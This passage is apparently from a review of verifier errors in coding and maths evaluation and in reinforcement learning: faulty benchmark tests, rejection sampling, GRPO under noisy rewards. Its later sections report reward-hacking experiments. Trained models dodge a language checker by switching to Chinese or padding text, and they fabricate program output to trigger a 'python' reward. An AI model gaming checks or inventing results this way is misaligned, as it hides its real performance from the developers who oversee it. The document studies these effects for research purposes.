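The official tests of contest sites also let wrong programs through. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, gave coding agents the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The agents wrote new tests without seeing the official ones or the submissions being checked. OpenAI's Codex exposed errors in 589 (2.9%) of the 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, across 74 of the 106 problems. Five agents together exposed errors in 906 (4.4%). Both counts are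 minimums, because the agents' tests also miss some wrong programs.

The official tests were still better than any single agent's. They caught 93.6% of the wrong programs among submissions that AtCoder had rejected, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' suites. Random inputs, limited to the same number per problem, fell 10.9 percentage points short of the official tests.

### Tests that reject correct programs

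Tests for contest problems usually check only a program's output, but tests for real software often check more. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks, gives a model a code repository and a description of a problem, usually a GitHub issue, then runs the model's patch against tests the model never sees. Developers wrote these tests to confirm the original fix, so the tests may check details of that fix that the description does not mention. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that engineers screened for such faults, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks meant to be longer and more realistic.

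Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call these tests "overspecified". The table contains two of their examples and two from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

| The report asks for | The tests also require | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A date-selection widget that doesn't crash on a very large year | The exact return value "0-0-0" | Aggarwal and Hu |
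| A template filter that joins an ordinary string to a lazily evaluated one | Addition of two lazily evaluated integers | Aggarwal and Hu |
| A diagram tool that reads Python type hints | A function named `get_annotation` | OpenAI |
| A solver for xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) that includes the root 0 when p divides a | Fixes for two other issues with the same solver | OpenAI |

A developer could fix the date widget by returning the date as the user submitted it, which the widget already does for other invalid dates. This fix would stop the crash but fail the test.

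OpenAI's engineers reviewed the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Tests enforced unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked unmentioned functionality in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, because tasks with unfair tests are more likely to be failed and so to enter the sample. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover the 362 tasks outside the sample.

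Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share of overspecified tasks in the whole benchmark. They had two language models read each task and its tests, and counted the task as overspecified if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the fine ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. Correcting the Verified figure for missed and wrongly flagged tasks hardly changes it. However, the known tasks were clear cases, and nobody has measured how accurate the method is on borderline tasks or how often it wrongly flags Pro tasks.

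The 30 leading submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen test requirements that the reports had not specified. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, and 61% passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Many of those they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

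The tests therefore wrongly rejected at most 61% of these patches. If all of them were correct, each leading submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks and 28 of the 30 would change rank. The same audit also cites evidence that the original tests accepted incorrect patches, since stronger tests rejected about 20% of the leading submissions' patches that had passed the original ones.

Overspecified tests also favour a model that has seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included knowledge of that parameter from the software's later history. Such tests systematically reject correct programs that lack the unstated details, so a score on these tasks partly measures memory.

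In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public Pro tasks are broken. An automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and engineers flagged 34.1%. Many of the broken tasks have overly strict tests or leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Others have tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%.

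By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the Pro tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a perfect score on the rest would give only 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of those passes, and in other cases the models may have guessed or remembered the missing detail.

### What happens when developers add tests

A suite accepts a program only if the program passes every test, so adding a test can never make the suite accept more programs. The false positive rate and the true positive rate can only fall or stay the same. The new test lowers completeness only if it is wrong and rejects correct programs.

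Chambon and colleagues measured both effects on their 257 problems. The added tests lowered the false positive rate on 120 problems and raised it on none. But the mean share of submissions labelled correct that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. If all the labels were right, J fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so the larger suite was slightly worse at separating correct programs from wrong ones. The real loss was smaller, because some submissions labelled correct had bugs that only the new tests exposed. The team inspected four problems by hand and found varied causes.

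| Problem | Wrong submissions accepted | Correct submissions accepted | What the new tests did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | Exposed real bugs, including three in submissions labelled correct |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | Exposed real bugs in submissions labelled correct |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | Used inputs so large that correct programs ran out of time |
| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | Used an input that the problem statement rules out |

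The false positive rate doesn't count correct programs that the tests reject, so on its own it would make the new tests for problem 67 look successful. The team therefore removed generated tests that too many correct submissions failed, then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of its correct submissions. Stricter filtering would have made the labels more accurate but left fewer, and probably easier, problems.

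The tests generated for AlphaCode had the same drawback. Chambon and colleagues cite a later audit of CodeContests in which only 67.1% of the tests made by altering existing inputs were valid. On more than 4,000 problems, the dataset's tests rejected nearly all correct submissions.

Expected outputs can be wrong as well as inputs. Liu and colleagues found 18 faults in HumanEval's reference solutions, equal to 11% of its tasks. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it applied a rule for 30-day months to all months. No original test exposed this fault. If EvalPlus had used that solution to compute its new expected outputs, the added tests would have rejected every correct program, so the team first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

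The formula for missed bugs also gives the chance that a suite contains no incorrect tests. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being incorrect, a suite of 105 tests has a 65% chance of containing at least one incorrect test. When Zheng and colleagues checked the method on an existing dataset, 94.5% of their generated tests were correct. At that rate, 6% of 50-test suites would contain no incorrect tests if the errors were independent.

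The errors can cluster. Xie and colleagues began with 729 programs that reproducibly failed Codex's tests. They withdrew 125 because the expected output was wrong, 123 of them from a single problem, and another 15 because of rounding differences. Across all five agents, they also excluded 1,094 submissions that failed only on inputs the problem did not allow. Without these checks, false alarms would have outnumbered the 906 confirmed bugs.

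A suite of unit tests runs a program instead of comparing its text, so two very different correct programs can both pass. A wrong program can also pass if no test input triggers its bug. Answer checkers mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that they can't match to the stored one.

Adding an equivalence rule, the usual fix for an answer checker, may therefore make it accept wrong answers, while adding a test, the usual fix for a test suite, may make it reject correct programs. An overspecified test behaves more like an answer checker because it compares a detail of the program, such as a function name or error message, with a stored version. It rejects other correct choices, just as a string comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2.

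## What do error rates alone predict about selection and training?

If a verifier's errors are random, its error rates and the model's accuracy determine what fraction of accepted responses are correct. The sign of J, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), determines whether training on the verdicts helps or harms. The rates are much worse at predicting how much accuracy a particular training run will lose. Unless stated otherwise, everything below assumes random errors, which behave differently from errors that a model can learn to trigger. Under this assumption, the verifier accepts every correct response with probability TPR and every wrong response with probability FPR.

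### Sampling until a response passes

Developers use verifiers to select responses as well as to score them. In rejection sampling, the model answers the same question repeatedly until the verifier accepts a response, and the developer keeps that one. Unit tests can select programs for users this way. A checker that needs a reference answer is more useful for filtering training data, because a new question has no reference answer.

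Suppose a share p of the model's responses to a question are correct. A response is both correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The sum of these is the acceptance rate, q, and the accuracy of the accepted responses is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR) = p·TPR / q

This is the verifier's precision on a single question. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula because each attempt is an independent draw, so a response accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first. The table applies the formula to the verifier from the earlier example, with a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1%.

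| Share of responses that are correct (p) | Acceptance rate (q) | Accuracy of accepted responses | Average attempts until one passes (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 99.2% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 10.5 |
| 1% | 1.85% | 46.5% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 7.9% | 92 |

On questions the model rarely solves, false acceptances matter far more than false rejections, which mostly just increase the number of attempts needed. When p is 1%, raising TPR from 86% to 100% increases the accuracy of accepted responses only from about 46% to 50%, while halving FPR instead increases it to 63%.

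With a limit of N attempts, the model can also fail because nothing passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending with a correct response is then

(p·TPR / q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success levels off at the first factor. When p is 1%, the chance of success is 7.9% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 46% after 1,000. With a perfect verifier, it would be 9.6%, 63% and almost 100%. The imperfect verifier does little harm when the budget is small, because the second factor then limits success, but it wastes most of a large budget.

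### Weak models, strong models and unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, used the original tests as the verifier, and treated the larger EvalPlus suite as ground truth. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

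Stroebl and colleagues calculated the share of passing programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar describes a related analysis as a replication of theirs, but it measures FPR, the share of wrong programs that passed. FPR rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

A stronger model can have a higher false positive rate (FPR) than a weaker one, yet fewer of its passing programs may be wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an FPR of 1.5%, while a strong one is right 87% of the time and has an FPR of 31%. If the tests accept every correct program, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's mistakes, but it makes far fewer of them. Because FPR can change with the model, a developer who switches to a better one has to measure it again.

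Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when wrong programs do damage. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of up to 8. Even with no penalty for sampling itself, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

This limit comes from mixing easy and hard questions. The formula for a single question can't produce it, because its accepted responses are equally accurate on every attempt. Suppose p is 60% for half the questions and 1% for the other half. After one attempt, nearly all the accepted responses are to easy questions, and 97% are correct. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted response, and only 73% are correct. If a wrong response does as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting responses to the hard questions does more harm than good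 on average, so the developer should stop early. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect in their data, so FPR also varied between tasks, contrary to the assumption of random errors.

### Stricter thresholds and the ROC curve

Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. Each threshold has a TPR and an FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A fixed rule-based program gives one point on this plot, but a program with an adjustable numerical tolerance can give several.

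A stricter threshold can raise the maximum accuracy that selection can reach. Suppose it lowers TPR from 86% to 40% and FPR from 1% to 0.1%. When p is 1%, the accuracy of accepted responses rises from 46% to 80%, and the average number of attempts per accepted response rises from 54 to 200. J falls from 0.85 to about 0.40, so a verifier with a higher J is not always better for selection.

A result by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, shows why. Their formula for accepting the first response that passes can be rearranged as

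accuracy of accepted responses − p = p(1 − p) × J / q

Selection improves accuracy only if J is positive, but the size of the improvement also depends on the acceptance rate, q. In the example, the stricter threshold roughly halves J but cuts q by almost three quarters, so the improvement is larger.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ROC curve and the model's initial accuracy fully determine how selection performs on a question. With a small budget, the developer has to use a lenient threshold, so performance depends on the part of the curve where TPR and FPR are both near 100%. With a very large budget, the threshold can be so strict that almost nothing passes, and performance depends on how steeply the curve rises from zero. If the model's initial accuracy is 1%, accuracy after selection levels off at 46% when that slope is 86 and at 91% when it is 1,000.

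The two ends of the curve barely constrain each other. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to a given budget are generally compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy, even for the usual concave curves. On one GSM8K question, two verifiers performed almost identically with few attempts but diverged with more. A developer who tests selection with 10 attempts per question therefore can't assume that the trend will continue to 1,000.

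They also compare rejection sampling with best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average amount of computation, but both methods reach the same limit because best-of-N also relies on the verifier's scores to choose a response.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

With a fixed budget, a developer can draw more responses, use a stronger model or spend more on checking. Iyengar tested SPLIT, a method for choosing among these options. It uses a small set of labelled responses to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and the verifier's error rates, then applies the success formula to each option. On new tasks, its best variants came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest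 model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

The formula has to be applied to each problem separately. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered MATH problems correctly in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in 10 attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent.

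Checking can also reduce the number of tasks solved when few attempts are allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of tasks with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts with a language model judge reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. With several attempts per task, filtering helped, and the best threshold became stricter as the number of attempts grew.

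Repeated checks help only if they bring new information. Iyengar replaced a single call to a language model judge with the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges. With 64 responses per question, this raised success on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 4.8 points. It made almost no difference on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

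### Why training can escape the ceiling

Training on verdicts resembles repeated selection. Developers often add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. Dorner and colleagues show formally that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible trained model produces responses in the same proportions as rejection sampling, so its accuracy stops at the same ceiling.

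That result treats the reward as a fixed function of the response, so a wrong response that passes once passes every time. If errors are instead random and independent at each check, a wrong response is rewarded with probability FPR and a correct one with probability TPR. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, a model that maximises its average reward will produce only correct responses. Random false acceptances therefore limit how accurate selection can be, because the developer acts on a single verdict, but they don't limit training in the same way, because it averages over many verdicts.

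Rad and colleagues calculate how fast GRPO learns from such verdicts. For a large group of responses to one question, the argument has four steps:

1. The average reward is the acceptance rate, q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR.
2. The reward is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by σ, which gives correct responses an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and wrong ones an average advantage of (FPR − q)/σ.
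4. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.

If 60% of responses are correct and the verifier has a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 1%, the average advantage is +0.68 for correct responses and −1.02 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.70. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.04, so the errors remove about a sixth of the learning signal.

Let w = 1 − p be the share of wrong responses. The model's tendency to answer wrongly can be written as a number z, where w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). GRPO changes z at a rate proportional to −w(1 − w) × J/σ, and each small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Together, these give

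dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The equation assumes small updates and no KL penalty. When there are several kinds of correct and wrong response, Rad and colleagues add a positive factor that changes the speed but not the direction.

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share has no tendency to change. If J is negative, the share grows until nearly every response is wrong. Learning is slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. A question that the model never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect verifier, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

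### Does noise change only the speed?

According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, random errors slow training but don't change its final outcome. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

That estimate ignores σ, which also changes. With a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%, the model does learn at half the speed it would with a perfect verifier when it is right half the time, but at about a ninth of that speed once it is right 99% of the time. At that point a perfect verifier gives rewards that are almost all 1, so σ is tiny and GRPO magnifies the few that differ. False rejections keep σ large, which reduces this magnification. Random errors can therefore slow learning only a little early in training but a great deal near the end.

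Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, which started at 12.8% accuracy. They trained it on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per group and no KL penalty, and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. The table shows average accuracy on 594 held-out problems over five runs.

| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
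|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, because the runs ended while their accuracies were still far apart. Rad and colleagues leave that question open. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly large compared with the small gains at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that, as the model got worse, more of its responses exceeded the length limit and automatically received no reward, which would have lowered J further.

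In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to a result about late training, when the share of wrong responses shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false rejections and only 1/t if there are some. But that result favours the verifier whose only errors are false acceptances, which is the opposite of what the two runs showed.

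The advantage gap, J/σ, explains the finding better. At an accuracy of 12.8% and with very large groups, it is 1.56 for the verifier that only makes false rejections and 0.68 for the one that only makes false acceptances. With groups of eight, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, but in the same order. When the model is wrong most of the time, frequent false acceptances reward many wrong answers in the group, so the rewards for the few correct answers stand out less.

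By the same calculation, false rejections do more harm than false acceptances once the model is right more than half the time, so false acceptances may be the worse error only on hard questions. The experiment can't settle this because accuracy never rose above about 21%.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested more directly whether extra computation makes up for noise. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, flipped some of the verdicts, and varied the number of responses per question. Models trained with flipped verdicts remained less accurate even with much more computation. The extra computation went into more responses per question rather than more training steps, so a very long run might still close the gap. But a developer with a realistic budget should expect random errors to lower final accuracy.

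### Experiments with flipped rewards

Results from other experiments range from almost no loss to complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi report results from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards for whole questions, and from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, who flipped whole groups or individual verdicts on programming tasks. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for noisy rewards in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, but the relevant results here are from the baseline models they trained without it. In the table, J is an average over all verdicts.

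| Experiment | What was flipped | J | Result, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions | 0.4 | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Up to 15% of groups | 0.7 or more | Best reward within 2 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual verdicts | 0.8 | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
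| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 30% of verdicts on wrong responses, 40% on correct ones | 0.3 | 52.6% on MATH, against 52.8% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 30% of verdicts on wrong responses, 40% on correct ones | 0.3 | 24.9% on MATH, against 52.2% |

J alone can't explain these results. The last two rows have the same J, benchmark and training method, but one model lost 0.2 points and the other 27.4. Across El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected runs, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since Qwen3-4B was the largest model they trained. Some of the variation may be chance, because Llama-3.2-3B lost more with a J of 0.7 than with a J of 0.3.

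The training budget explains part of the disagreement. With a J of 0.1, a model learns at roughly a tenth of the normal speed, so a run with a fixed number of steps ends long before it can catch up. Consistent with this, the final accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K was 74.3% without errors and fell steadily from 71.1% to 48.4% as J decreased from 0.8 to 0.1. Different measures also contribute to the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues' figure for flipped groups is the best reward reached during training, which hides any later decline, while El Mansouri and colleagues report accuracy at the end.

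Random errors that would otherwise only slow training can permanently lower accuracy when regularisation limits how far the model can change. With a KL penalty, training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the original model, and random errors weaken only the pull of the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the model then settles at a strictly lower accuracy, however long it trains. When Rad and colleagues add the penalty to their equation, the balance point also depends on J. The claim that errors affect "rate, not fate" therefore holds only without a KL penalty.

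The theorem doesn't specify the size of the loss, which can be tiny. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and the verifier has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%. With a very strong penalty (a weight of 2), El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 67%, compared with 76% for a perfect verifier. With a weight of 0.2, both accuracies exceed 99.9%. The penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 30-point loss unless it was very strong.

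Clipping, another restraint, limits how much a single update can change the probability of a response. El Mansouri and colleagues did not use it in their main runs. When they restored it in a short test, accuracy with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some of the reported damage may therefore come from an unusual training setup.

The distribution of errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues' models tolerated flipped groups better than flipped individual verdicts, even at a lower J. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. A group with identical verdicts produces no update, so flipping every verdict on 16 correct responses changes nothing. Flipping one verdict gives that response an advantage of −3.87. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being flipped, about four in five such groups would contain at least one flip.

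Lv and colleagues flipped every verdict on some questions, which also departs from the assumption of random errors. J is −1 for those questions and +1 for the others. An average J of 0.2 predicts improvement only if what the model learns from the unflipped questions carries over to the flipped ones. That may depend on what the model could already do, which would help explain why Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more flips than Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model's score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% despite the flips. Such a large rise suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had, and a weak signal may be enough to do that.

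### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

A random reward has a J of zero, so the equation predicts no systematic improvement. However, Gupta and Joshi describe how *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers.

The effect doesn't extend to all models or tests. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen2.5-Math's gain disappeared on AIME 2025. Even Qwen models showed no such gain in two of the experiments above when J was zero. Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, and Qwen2.5-7B did not learn when Lv and colleagues flipped half the questions.

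Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies a habit the model already has, reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on MATH-500. The limit is proportional to a choice's current probability. With a 20% limit, an update can raise a probability of 1% only to 1.2%, while a probability of 90% has room to rise all the way to 100%. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already does often.
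- **Contamination.** Wu and colleagues argue that the model had seen the test questions before. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and attribute them to the strength of the model.

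The clipping explanation is compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory. They show that clipping has only a second-order effect on learning, but when J is zero the main effect vanishes and only small ones remain. It is unclear whether such a small effect can produce a gain of 21 points. Contamination explains why the gain was large on an old benchmark and mostly absent on a new one, but not why training with random rewards would bring out memorised answers. The explanations could each be partly right. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

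Whichever explanation is right, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the verifier was accurate. Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, so only 7.7 points depended on correct verdicts. The problem could affect much of the evidence on noisy verifiers, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a comparison model on random rewards, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks published after the model's training data ended.

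## When does training exploit a verifier's systematic errors?

Training exploits a systematic error when the model already makes a mistake that the verifier accepts, and makes it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The damage is greatest when the mistake replaces correct work and the verifier accepts it on many questions. Systematic false rejections usually do less harm, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Error rates measured before training predict these outcomes poorly, because the rates change as the model learns what the verifier accepts.

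### Injected errors on an arithmetic task

To measure how a verifier's errors affect training, researchers need to know the true reward. Egashira and colleagues therefore chose a task that can be checked perfectly, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. They added errors to the checker, trained models on its faulty verdicts, and used the perfect checker to track real progress. When trained without added errors, their two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new questions per step.

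They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes almost no errors. It is delayed if the true reward lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. It plateaus if the true reward stops rising at a lower level, and collapses if the true reward eventually falls. The table shows accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
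|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that lack `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
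| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The initial error rate did not predict these results well. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. Accepting every response that contained "python" left Qwen unable to do the task, although the false positive rate was very low at the start.

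"Delay" understates the effect in some of the OLMo runs. After 500 steps, the model was still 13.5 points behind the ideal run when the checker rejected correct answers at random, and 8.9 points behind when it rejected answers without `\[`. The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they seem to. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often. Much of the rise to 64% or 69% could therefore come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

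### Why rejecting a format only delays learning

The marker `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and both models often used it. Suppose a group contains two correct responses, one with the marker and one without, and the checker rejects the one with it. GRPO then makes the marker less likely. Once the model stops using it, the checker's verdicts are accurate for the rest of training.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme version of this with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models learned to produce answers it accepted. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misclassify the text. Learning started later than with the format error but then followed a similar course.

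A model can escape this way only if it sometimes produces a correct response that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects every answer in a domain, there is nothing to reinforce, and training there can at best plateau. An answer checker that can't parse a particular reference answer has the same effect on that one question. So the delay seen in these experiments is a fair prediction when false rejections depend on the model's style, but too optimistic when they depend on the question.

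### Why accepting near-misses stops progress

With a 10% tolerance and a correct answer of 79.637, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. Giving an answer in that range is much easier than getting every digit right. By about step 50, the false positive rate in these runs had risen to nearly 100%, so almost every response earned the reward, most groups produced no update, and learning stalled. Accuracy didn't collapse, because estimating a sum well is compatible with calculating it exactly.

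Egashira and colleagues got a worse result when they repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that could already estimate well. Its true reward eventually fell at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. The cascade in Xin's audit uses the same tolerance. That is harmless for small whole numbers, but it was enough to stop the model from improving at decimal arithmetic.

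Egashira and colleagues compared a symmetric tolerance around the correct answer with a one-sided tolerance half as wide, placed entirely above or entirely below it. The one-sided tolerance had a lower initial false positive rate, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushes the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

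The example shows why this is plausible. The correct answer is in the middle of the range from 71.7 to 87.6, so a model that aims for it has the most room for error. If the checker accepts only 79.637 to 87.6, the correct answer is at the edge, and a model that aims for it but lands slightly low gets no reward. Aiming for about 83.6 leaves room for error on both sides, so the most reliable way to pass is to give a wrong answer. A developer who compared the two checkers by J before training would choose the one-sided checker, because both accept all correct answers and it accepts fewer wrong ones.

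### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

The words "Certainly" and "python" both guaranteed a reward, but they led to different outcomes because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it before ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, most of which was correct. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program they could not run, then made up its output. In one example, the made-up output was about −33.05, while the correct answer was 79.637.

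Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ

Here t is the trigger, Sₜ is the set of responses that contain it, |Sₜ| is their number, and A*(y) is the advantage of response y under a perfect verifier. A positive value means responses with the trigger are correct more often than the rest.

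As calculated earlier, in a group of 16 responses of which 4 are correct, a perfect verifier gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a phrase appears in four responses and three of them are correct, its conditional advantage is (3 × 1.73 − 0.58) / 4, or about +1.15. If only one of the four is correct, the same proportion as in the whole group, the conditional advantage is zero. If none is correct, it is −0.58.

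To test whether this measure predicts outcomes, they chose phrases of three tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They then trained 51 copies of the model, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one particular phrase.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
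| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition and mostly calculated correctly |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase while mostly calculating correctly |
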